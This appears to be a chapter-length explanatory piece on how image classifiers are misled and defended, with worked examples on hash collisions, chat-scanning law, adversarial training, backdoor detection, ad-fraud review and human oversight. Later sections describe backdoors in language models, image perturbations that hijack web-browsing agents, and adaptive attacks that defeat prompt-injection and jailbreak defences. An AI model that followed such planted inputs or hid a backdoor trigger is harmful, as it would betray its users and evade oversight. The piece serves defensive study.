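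Human review should catch most of the remaining false matches. If all 30 pictures show dogs and sunsets, an employee will see the mistake at once. The hardest case is a crafted picture that resembles what the reviewer expects, such as legal pornography whose performers look young. The reviewer may not be able to tell it from an illegal picture by looking at a small copy, and knows that two programs have already matched it to one. The company could reduce this risk by letting reviewers compare the flagged picture with its supposed match, though that would expose more people to abuse pictures.

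None of these checks protects people if someone tampers with the list. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that an attacker might add or delete entries in a hash database. A government could try to add the codes of political pictures to find out who has copies. Apple said it would include only codes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries, and its reviewers would have refused to report a political cartoon as abuse, provided they were free to refuse.

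Together, the safeguards made it unlikely that crafted dog pictures would lead to an arrest. People could still object that Apple would be searching photographs on its customers' own phones, or that a stranger might look at private pictures after a false match. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and later dropped it. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) links to Tsai's December 2022 report on the plan's end.

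### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker can also use false matches to overload reviewers, an availability attack that works even if no reviewer believes the matches. Suppose a team can check 10,000 pictures a day and normally receives 9,000. An attacker adds 5,000 crafted false positives a day for ten days. The backlog grows by 4,000 a day to 40,000, so a report of a child in danger may wait four days. After the attack stops, the team can clear only 1,000 pictures a day from the backlog and needs another 40 days to catch up.

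Each way to reduce the backlog has a drawback. Reviewers can spend less time on each picture, but they will make more mistakes. The company can require closer matches, which would miss more real ones, or pass pictures to the police unchecked, which moves the backlog to the police. The attack is serious only if the pictures are varied enough that somebody has to look at each one, because reviewers can dismiss copies of the same few pictures all at once.

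Apple's threshold would have made flooding harder, because an attacker would have needed about 30 matches in each account to reach a reviewer. Reviewers would never have seen pictures scattered among many accounts. Services that review single matches lack that protection.

### Where European scanning stands

European lawmakers are now debating whether companies may scan private messages, and whose messages they may scan. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order companies to search messages, including encrypted ones, for abuse material. Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council, which represents the member states, removed mandatory scanning from its version in November 2025.

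Meanwhile, companies scanned voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 after Parliament refused to extend it, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. In July the EU restored it until 3 April 2028, this time explicitly excluding end-to-end encrypted communications (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan voluntarily, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

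The permanent law was still unsettled at the beginning of December 2026. Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects, with a judge's approval (Rudl (2026), *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*), while the Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. A sixth round of talks ended in late September without agreement on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). A Council paper of 27 November, summarised in HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*, offered Parliament orders against individual users or parts of a service, but these would add to voluntary scanning rather than replace it. Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next round was due on 8 December.

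In June, Meister (2026) published leaked documents in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that showed a provisional agreement to exclude encrypted content. But Reuter reports that the Irish presidency of the Council now wants to remove this explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would permit client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before encrypting it. NeuralHash was also meant to run on the device, which let outsiders obtain a copy and craft collisions against it. A company that scans on its own servers can at least keep its hash function away from attackers.

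On 1 December, 594 researchers published an open letter asking the EU to reject indiscriminate scanning; Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?* later put the number at 629. They argue that perceptual hashes are less precise and secure than supporters claimed, and that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent users (The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*). According to F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle*, they think targeted attacks could lead to false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people.

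The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse pictures from the internet, disagrees. Its chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, had earlier dismissed such objections as "misconceptions" about how detection works, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. The charity says that matching known pictures is effective and that companies already do it. Both sides could be right, since a hash that rarely errs on ordinary pictures may still err on crafted ones. Press accounts of the letter don't name anyone framed this way by an attacker, so the hundreds of thousands are an estimate of what could happen.

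Parliament's approach would leave attackers much less to gain because companies would search only the messages of suspects named by a judge. Sending crafted pictures to anyone else would achieve nothing, and attackers would have few accounts through which to flood the system. The Internet Watch Foundation objects that abuse is too widespread for searches of individual suspects to find enough of it.

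Under the present exemption, the risk of a wrongful accusation depends partly on whether a person looks at a match before the company reports it. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* said in July that companies may forward a suspected case only after a person has confirmed it. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* calls that too sweeping. It says companies must ensure human oversight of their systems in general, but the explicit duty to confirm a case before forwarding it applies mainly to pictures not previously identified as abuse and to suspected grooming of children. If Kosmo is right, a company could report a user whose photograph of a dog matched a known abuse picture before anyone had looked at the photograph.

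## Making the classifier harder to mislead

A person who reviews a match can correct the classifier's mistake only after it happens. Researchers have also spent more than a decade trying to prevent crafted inputs from causing such mistakes. They designed most of their defences for small changes to image files, but scammers and armies mostly mislead classifiers in other ways.

### Training on crafted inputs

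In adversarial training, a program crafts inputs against the model while the model is still learning, and teaches it the right labels for them. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with putting this in the form that most researchers now use:

find the parameters w that minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest L(w, x + d, y) with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel i.

The inner part, "the largest L", is the attacker's problem from earlier, and the outer part is ordinary training. No program can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program runs a many-step gradient attack on each batch, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. With ten attack steps, a batch takes about 11 gradient computations instead of one.

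The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The attacker may change each pixel by up to eight of its 255 brightness levels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones. An undefended model usually labels almost none of the attacked images correctly.

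The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of the unaltered images right, so the robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. The 98 CIFAR-10 models tested under this limit were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Robustness is harder to achieve on more realistic pictures. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the 30 robust models average 73% on unaltered images and 47% under attack, even though the attacker can change each pixel by only four levels. The newest models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024.

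Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what share of inputs are crafted. Goodfellow suggested choosing the model that does best on the expected mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. If an ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall once attacks exceed about 7.3% of inputs. On almost every police camera, people in adversarial shirts make up a smaller share than that. But the 7.3% threshold applies only if all mistakes are equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the threshold falls to 0.08%.

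Goodfellow's example shows how unreliable such a calculation can be. He calculated a break-even point of 7.1% for ImageNet, using a defence called adversarial logit pairing, and warned that a smarter attack could lower the defence's measured accuracy. Within weeks, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reported an attack that reduced a network trained this way to 0.6% accuracy.

Adversarial training would probably have made the ad blocker Percival less vulnerable to the changes that hid ads from it, because they altered each pixel by only two to four levels. An ad network could respond by making larger changes. The pornographic pictures on Baidu and Weibo were distorted far more than such training covers, but the spammers seem to have used a fixed set of distortions, so a platform could have trained its detector on those. Goodfellow says the defender usually wins when the attacker has to move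 first. Defense is harder when the attacker can study the new detector and change the distortions.

Training on altered pixels would not have stopped page cloaking, because the classifier labelled the decoy page correctly. The same is true of the phones in Weckert's handcart and the false visits in advertising profiles.

### Cleaning the input, or rejecting it

It takes less work to leave the model unchanged and process the image before classifying it. Kilany and Mahfouz divide these methods into detection, which checks for crafted inputs; removal, which transforms every input; and purification, which cleans only suspicious inputs so that genuine users are not rejected more often. Blur and JPEG compression are simple forms of removal. They worked well against Kurakin and colleagues' many-step attacks, which were not designed to withstand them.

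Suppose a cleaning program rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.54 becomes 0.5, even if the attacker first brightens it by 0.001. The gradient is therefore zero, so the gradient-sign formula produces no change to the pixel, and the defence looks perfect in a test with a standard attack. But if the attacker brightens the pixel by 0.02, it rises to 0.56, which the program rounds to 0.6. The pixel the classifier receives has then changed by 0.1, five times as much as the attacker changed it.

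Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence removes the gradient the attacker was following but doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. Goodfellow notes that inputs crafted against another model often still work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked such defences more directly. They ran the real cleaning step on the picture but computed the gradient as if that step had done nothing or had been a smooth approximation of itself. If a defence transformed the picture at random, they averaged over the transformations, as others had done for cameras. Of nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year, seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

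Detectors of crafted inputs have a similar weakness. If D is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker can include it in the calculation:

find the d that maximises L(x + d, y) − c × D(x + d), within the same limits.

The number c sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. A detector helps only if few changes both mislead the classifier and look normal to the detector, but a picture with thousands of pixels usually allows many. Carlini and Wagner beat ten detectors in 2017 with attacks of this general kind.

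Newer cleaning programs use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to redraw the picture without the perturbation. *DiffBreak* (Kassis et al., 2025) argued that earlier tests had computed the gradients through these models wrongly. With the gradients corrected, the attack steered the redrawing itself towards the attacker's answer.

Cleaning can still stop people who don't adapt. For example, heavy JPEG compression removed most of the effect of the computed fog in satellite images, and an attacker who can't see the agency's results wouldn't know the agency was using it. Cleaning can't remove printed spectacles or a patterned shirt without damaging the rest of the picture. Detection suits ad review better than ad blocking, because a platform that finds signs of tampering can refuse the ad or send it to an employee.

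### Letting the attacker move second

After 2018, researchers were expected to test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of how the defence works, but many did this badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and got around all of them. They tailored an attack to each defence by identifying the part it relied on and writing a simple loss function that targeted that part. Some of the original attacks had failed because they were too complicated to optimise well.

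Testing has since become more standardised. AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning, one of which uses queries instead of gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was often over 10 percentage points lower than the original papers had reported. The RobustBench leaderboard, from which Bunzel took his 186 models, ranks defences by their AutoAttack results. It excludes some kinds of defence that mainly obstruct gradients, and accepts results from custom attacks that lower a model's accuracy further.

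A standard suite of attacks gives an upper limit on robustness, because it may miss an attack that works. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. On CIFAR-10, its new attack caused errors in 455 cases that the standard suite missed. The new attack, though stronger overall, missed 263 cases in which the suite caused errors.

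Adaptive testing mainly requires expert time, though it may need less in future. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) collects published defences, including adversarial logit pairing, to test whether language models can break them without human help. Companies could use such a model to test a classifier before release, but attackers could also use one to find inputs that mislead the classifier afterwards.

These tests assume that the attacker knows everything, which is a stricter condition than most advertisers face. A platform might reasonably use a defence that an expert with access to its parameters could break, as long as the platform doesn't assume that good results against past attacks mean it is protected against new ones.

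### Proofs, and how little they cover

A certified defence replaces testing with a proof. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put into its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, works with any image classifier. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, labels them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share p of the votes, which must be more than half, then no change shorter than

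r = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Length means Euclidean distance: square the change to every value in the picture, add up the squares and take the square root.

With noise of 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the classifier changes its label at a flat boundary and 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the original is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from that boundary. Moving the picture that far towards the boundary ties the vote. The proof shows that a curved boundary can't give a smaller radius.

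Classifiers commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A change at the guaranteed radius of 0.64, spread evenly over these values, alters each by 0.0016, less than half of one brightness level. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length √3, or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. At two brightness levels per value, the faint changes that misled Percival would have a length of about 3.0, nearly five times the radius. A patch 50 pixels square that alters every value by 0.5 would have a length of 43. The classifier may still withstand some of these changes, since the radius is only a guaranteed minimum.

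Raising the vote share doesn't help much. The program has to estimate p from a sample, and even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, it can prove with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least about 0.99993. That gives a radius of 1.9, barely enough to cover the one white pixel. More noise extends the radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

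The proof also starts from the picture that the classifier receives, so if a bomber has tyres on its wings, the tyres are already in that picture. If 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "no aircraft", the certificate guarantees that small changes won't change this wrong answer. It doesn't cover how the classifier would have labelled the same bomber without tyres, or a man without his patterned shirt. It doesn't cover false beards or cloaked pages for the same reason.

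Other proofs deal with patches, where the attacker can change a small area completely. *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), labels the picture under each of a set of grey masks, placed so that at least one covers any patch up to a chosen size, wherever it is. If the labels differ, it adds a second mask to each picture that got a minority label. It accepts that label only if it stays the same wherever the second mask is placed, and otherwise returns the majority label.

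The guarantee holds for any picture that gets the right label under every pair of masks. If someone then adds a patch, one mask hides it completely, and the label under that mask stays right whichever second mask the program adds. A wrong label caused by the patch fails the same test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. With 36 masks, certifying a picture means checking 630 pairs. On ImageNet, the method labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture.

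This guarantee is much more realistic, but it depends on the size and number of patches. Sharif's spectacle frames covered about 6.5% of the image, and Du and colleagues laid three separate strips around a car. Larger masks would cover larger patches, but they might also hide the face. A mask that removes a patterned shirt or tyres laid on a wing also removes most of the person or the wing. The method could in principle help against a small crafted picture that makes an ad blocker hide the post next to it, but it would have to be adapted for detectors that draw boxes around objects.

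For cameras, Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend several partial checks instead of one defence. A system can check for tracks that break or change identity suddenly, and for disagreement between visible and thermal cameras. The second check would catch most printed shirts, because the wearer would show up clearly in the thermal image but have no box in the visible one, though the heated T-shirt was designed to defeat both cameras. Dela Cruz and colleagues also warn that many apparent improvements disappear when the camera or the distance changes.

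### Looking for backdoors

None of these methods is meant to find a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to develop methods that can. Teams submitted detectors, which the programme ran on hidden collections of clean and sabotaged models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

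Weight analysis computes statistics from a model's parameters and looks for patterns typical of sabotaged models. It is fast, but it needs examples to learn from and works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion uses the attacker's own mathematics to search for a small change that pushes many inputs to the same wrong output, and flags the model if it finds one that works suspiciously well. This takes far more computation than weight analysis.

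The table gives results as AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen sabotaged model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds in 2020 and 2021 | Not given | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
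| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Not given | 1.00 |

These are good scores for picking out suspects, but sabotage is probably much rarer among purchased models than in the tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of sabotaged models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and one model in 100 has a backdoor. Among 1,000 models, it would flag nine sabotaged ones and 99 clean ones. Some of the clean ones would also be vulnerable, because models can learn harmful shortcuts without sabotage, such as associating grass with cows. Reese and colleagues call these natural Trojans. An attacker could exploit one like a planted backdoor.

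The perfect score for language models didn't hold when the triggers were less reliable. The triggers in that round worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later took four detectors that had scored 1.00 and tested them on 12 models with weaker triggers, and the worst result was close to guessing. Detectors for an earlier question-answering task mostly lost less than 0.05 in a similar test. How reliable a trigger must be depends on the attacker's purpose. A bomber that must stay hidden on ten satellite passes needs a reliable trigger, since one that works half the time would succeed on all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. A scammer with thousands of ads could use the weaker trigger.

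Removing a backdoor proved harder than detecting one. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the trigger's effect it removed by the share of ordinary accuracy it kept. A repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One method for road-sign classifiers scored at least 0.94. On language models, the best score was 0.52, and the trigger still worked about 66% of the time. Another team cut the trigger's success rate to about 40%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a four-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely.

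Trigger inversion would have a fair chance of finding the white square on a bomber's wing, because it works best on small, consistent triggers. But it needs the model's parameters, and an agency that buys a company's finished analysis of satellite images won't have these unless its contract requires the company to hand them over. The method also doesn't help against tyres, scam pages or shirts, because these mislead models that nobody has sabotaged.

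### From laboratory tools to field tests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in the hope of finding defences that would work against broad classes of attack. Its most visible products are tools for testing, including Armory, a test platform, further work on IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and APRICOT, a set of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. These make it easier to find out that a defence fails under ordinary lighting or against a known attack, but they don't guarantee that a classifier will resist deception.

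DARPA's newer SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is setting up a team to attack military systems that use AI, such as autonomous ground vehicles and drones, under realistic conditions. Its methods include poisoned data, physical patches and model theft, combined with cyberattacks and electronic warfare. SABER measures vulnerability but is not itself a defence. It could show how attacks perform against a whole system that the attackers didn't build, which is evidence that almost all the physical experiments lack. Advertising platforms could set up similar teams more cheaply, since attacking their own ad review requires only accounts, pages and permission.

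### Have larger models reduced the problem?

Most of the defences above were designed for classifiers with one narrow task. Platforms and agencies now also use large multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text and are trained on far more varied material. These models may well be harder to mislead. Some older transfer attacks have almost stopped working on them. A model given the advertisement, the landing page and the words inside the picture can also detect mismatches between them, so a crafted picture alone may not be enough to mislead it.

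Letting a model reason for longer may also help. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this on two reasoning models. In many tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training. Exceptions included tasks whose rules were open to interpretation. Ad review often involves such rules, as Meta's disagreement with the Singapore police showed.

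One reason for pessimism is that Jia and colleagues' improved attack still succeeded 67% of the time on the newest models they tested. Checking each picture with two models would reduce that to 45% if their errors were independent, but they aren't, because the same picture tends to mislead both.

More computation can also give an attacker more targets. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered one product picture on a shopping page, less than 5% of the page's pixels, and got web-browsing agents to pursue the attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases. Some agents used a second model to check their work or compare possible actions. When the researchers also attacked that model, the attacks succeeded more often. This doesn't contradict the OpenAI result, which involved a longer chain of reasoning rather than a separate checker that looks at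 the same crafted picture. But a platform can't assume that every added step makes review safer.

Prompt injection is a further problem, which older image classifiers didn't have. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Attackers' originally reported success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Input cleaning for images had failed in a similar way.

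How well a current model resists an attack depends on the attacker. A scammer who reuses a published attack from 2024, or hides a plain instruction to approve the page, will probably fail more often than before. Someone who runs the newest code has a better than even chance of making the model misdescribe a picture. There is less evidence about physical methods such as tyres, shirts and disguises. A model trained on more varied pictures may well recognise a bomber covered in tyres, as journalists did, but the experiments on commercial models tested only altered image files.

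## Limiting the harm a wrong output can do

None of these defences stops every crafted input, so operators also need to limit what an attacker gains when the classifier is wrong. For example, they can require a second check or a delay before anyone acts on its output.

### Checks that fail separately

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of crafted inputs. If their misses are unrelated, an input gets past both 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But if half the inputs that mislead the first check also mislead the second, 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% get past both. Out of 10,000 crafted advertisements, 500 would get through instead of 100, even though each check still misses only 10%.

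The value of a second check depends on how often it misses inputs that have already beaten the first, which testing each check separately doesn't measure. An operator can estimate this rate by collecting inputs that got past one check and running the other on them, but the estimate holds only for the attacks in the collection. An attacker who can practise on the first check will send only inputs that beat it, so the pair in this example would then miss 50% of them. An attacker who knows about both checks can design an input to fool both. The heated T-shirt, for example, was designed to fool both visible and infrared cameras.

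It is hard to make checks independent because they usually have something in common. Two image models may have learned from the same photographs, and two cameras record the same false beard. The same scammer may write the advertisement, the landing page and the customer reviews, and make them agree. Every check on a platform applies the same policies, so an ad that the policies allow passes every check. Checks are less likely to fail together if an attacker has to beat each one in a different way. Tyres placed on an aircraft may confuse a program that looks for wings in a photograph, but they don't hide the aircraft from radar or stop fuel trucks from driving up to it.

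The operator also has to decide what happens when the two checks disagree. Suppose each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs and misses 10% of crafted ones, and all their errors are independent. If one flag is enough, the pair wrongly flags about 2% of harmless inputs and misses 1% of crafted ones. If both must flag an input, the pair wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless inputs but misses 19% of crafted ones. An agency looking for bombers can let either check send an image to an analyst, because a wrong flag only wastes the analyst's time. A company deciding whether to report somebody to the police has good reason to require both, as Apple planned to do with its second hash.

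### Limits on repeated attempts

Limiting submissions slows attackers who learn by trial and error, because they need many attempts. If a platform allowed each account 100 submissions a day, a search of 10,000 queries, like the one for the forehead patch, would take 100 days using one account.

With 100 accounts, though, it would take one day. Horwitz paid $30 or less to set up each agency account he rented for his test of Meta, according to the Reuters series reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, so 100 would cost at most $3,000. The platform could look for nearly identical pictures from different accounts, but honest advertisers also try dozens of versions of an ad to see which sells best.

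Query limits do not stop attacks crafted on another model, which need no trials, or attacks on an ad blocker that opponents can download. They also do little against skilled attackers. The winners of the phishing contest used 320 queries, which they could have made within four days under the same limit.

### Checking who the advertiser is

Limits and bans work better if the platform knows who is behind each account. In an identity check, the advertiser supplies documents and the platform confirms them before running any ads. That way, a banned advertiser can't simply sign up again under an invented name.

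According to Reuters (2025), Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify every advertiser, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta says that verified advertisers supplied 70% of its revenue in 2025, up from 55% at the end of 2024. These percentages aren't comparable, because Google's is a share of advertisers and Meta's is a share of revenue. A few large companies could account for most of Meta's 70%.

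Taiwan and Singapore require verification, and Meta's tests found that it immediately cut scam ads there by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry says stricter rules reduced investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. But the ministry's figures cover two kinds of scam over a longer period, during which Taiwan also scanned Meta's ads with its own AI system and opened a portal for public complaints. Meta's figure is probably a better estimate of the effect of verification alone, though it is a maximum and Meta was resisting the requirement.

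Verification leaves a lot of bad advertising in place. An analysis by Meta in Taiwan found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details, so the second group would have produced a third of the combined total. Consultants working for Meta found that Chinese advertisers used AI tools to forge documents in case Meta asked for them. A scammer can also rent somebody else's account, as Horwitz did, although he wrote in the Taipei Times (2025) that Meta's system still blocked him from aiming his ads at Taiwan or Singapore.

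A national requirement to verify advertisers can also move the harm to other countries. When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its software showed their ads more often to users elsewhere. If the added showings equal those blocked in Taiwan, Taiwan's figures improve but the worldwide total doesn't change. Meta's staff concluded that verification would have to be global to avoid this.

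Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best with other tools. The evidence from Taiwan supports this but doesn't explain why Meta held back from a measure its own staff considered effective.

### When the platform earns from the error

The internal documents give a financial reason. Meta estimated that verifying everyone would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. A platform that misses a fraudulent ad gets paid for it, while the people who click on it bear most of the loss.

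Fines can change this calculation if they are large enough. Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. If an ad earned Meta $500 (an invented figure), running it would be profitable only if the chance of a fine were below 1 in 360. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Elsewhere, according to documents described in the series reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk.

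Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* describes a small experiment that supports the same conclusion. A reporter submitted the same ad in Britain and Australia, promising returns of 10% a week, and in both countries did not declare that it was for financial services. Meta blocked the ad and asked for proof of authorisation in Australia, which can fine it up to A$50 million for failing to detect scams. It approved the ad in Britain, where it faced no such fine. One ad per country is weak evidence, and the reporter withdrew the British ad soon after approval, so later checks had no chance to catch it.

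Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found 1,052 ads from unauthorised advertisers on Meta's platforms in one week of November 2025. About 590 came from advertisers the regulator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have stopped those with a list of the reported names, without a better classifier. Meta says it acts on the vast majority of reports within days.

Meta's record in China suggests that the amount of fraud depended heavily on how hard the company tried to stop it. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

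The same incentive can distort measurements by outsiders. In Japan, Meta's staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people used to look for scams in its public ad archive, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Stone pointed out that this also removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram, so users benefited. But if there were 100,000 scam ads and a regulator's usual searches found 1,000 of them, deleting those 1,000 would reduce the regulator's count to zero while 99% of the scams kept running. A regulator can avoid this by changing its searches or taking a random sample.

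Google also earns money from ads it should reject, yet it pays to verify most of its advertisers. The incentive to accept bad ads therefore doesn't determine what a platform will do, but it is a good reason not to let the platform alone judge how well its ad review works.

### Looking at the landing page again

A landing page that is honest when the platform approves it may be a scam an hour later. The platform can revisit the page at unpredictable times and compare it with the approved version. This works well against an advertiser who swaps the page for everybody, but less well against cloaking services such as 1Campaign, which try to recognise the platform's visits.

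The platform can make its visits look like those of ordinary customers, with common phones and home internet addresses. If the cloaking service still recognises 95% of these visits, one visit has a 5% chance of finding the scam, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent visits will find it. If all 20 come from one block of addresses that the service already knows, they may all fail and be no more useful than a single visit.

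Honest shops also change their pages to update prices and add seasonal offers. Rejecting every page that differs from the approved version would block them, so another classifier or a person has to judge whether the change matters.

Customers see the page that the scammer wants them to see, so their complaints are a useful separate signal if somebody reads them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about messages from fraudsters, rather than ads, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Platforms also can't remove an ad automatically after a few complaints, because a competitor could then send false ones.

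### A person before the consequences

People can notice things a classifier was never trained to look for, but there are far too many inputs for people to check them all. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025. Reviewing them at 10 seconds each would take about 12,800 people working 1,800 hours a year, and at a minute each it would take nearly 77,000. WTOP reports that Matt Seitz of the University of Wisconsin-Madison told the Associated Press the problem was too large for people to manage directly.

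Platforms usually send human reviewers only the ads that a classifier has flagged. These reviewers can correct false positives, but they never see ads that the classifier confidently approved. To find false negatives, the platform also has to send them a random sample of approved ads.

The harm also depends on what happens while a case awaits review. Meta leaves flagged agency ads up until a person reviews them, which protects honest advertisers from wrongful removal, but according to an internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to achieve their goals. If an ad appears 5,000 times an hour and review takes three days, it appears 360,000 times before anyone can remove it. Suspending the ad during review would protect users but could cost an honest shop three days of sales. The platform could instead cap how often a flagged ad appears until someone reviews it.

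In surveillance, the usual danger is that the reviewer decides too quickly. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that before approving a strike, they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli army said its analysts had to examine every target independently.

More time wouldn't help reviewers who defer to the classifier. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled experiments on decision software, much of it medical, and found that people given wrong advice by the software were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people working without it. A reviewer who knows that the classifier has flagged someone is therefore not a fully independent check. A reviewer who would be wrong in 10% of cases alone may be wrong in 50% of the cases the classifier got wrong. Both would then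 be wrong in 5% of all cases, as in the earlier example, instead of 1%.

Fussey and Murray (2019) observed something similar in their *Independent Report* on the London police's trials of live face recognition. Of the 42 matches they analysed, operators rejected 16 and accepted 26. Police lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were not the person on the watch list. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, the operators caught only 16 of at least 30 wrong matches. Some operators may have deferred to the system, while others may have found the faces hard to tell apart. No one is known to have tried to mislead those cameras, and a crafted match could be harder to spot.

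An operator can make review more independent by having reviewers decide before they see the classifier's score. Adding cases with known answers to the queue would also show whether reviewers are approving everything. Both measures take time, so they are easier to apply to a few watch-list matches than to millions of ads.

### Records of where the data came from

The measures so far deal with wrong outputs from a model that nobody has tampered with. If someone has poisoned the training data, the operator also needs to find the false examples and remove their effects from the model.

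NIST's taxonomy of attacks helps an operator work out what to guard against. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For example, the white square on the bomber's wing is an attack on a predictive system, made during training, by someone who wants false negatives and can add labelled pictures but doesn't need to know the finished parameters. They match attacks with defences and describe the limits of common defences. They also warn that the damage may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure around a model as well as in the model. Their guidance is voluntary, and they don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on what the system is for.

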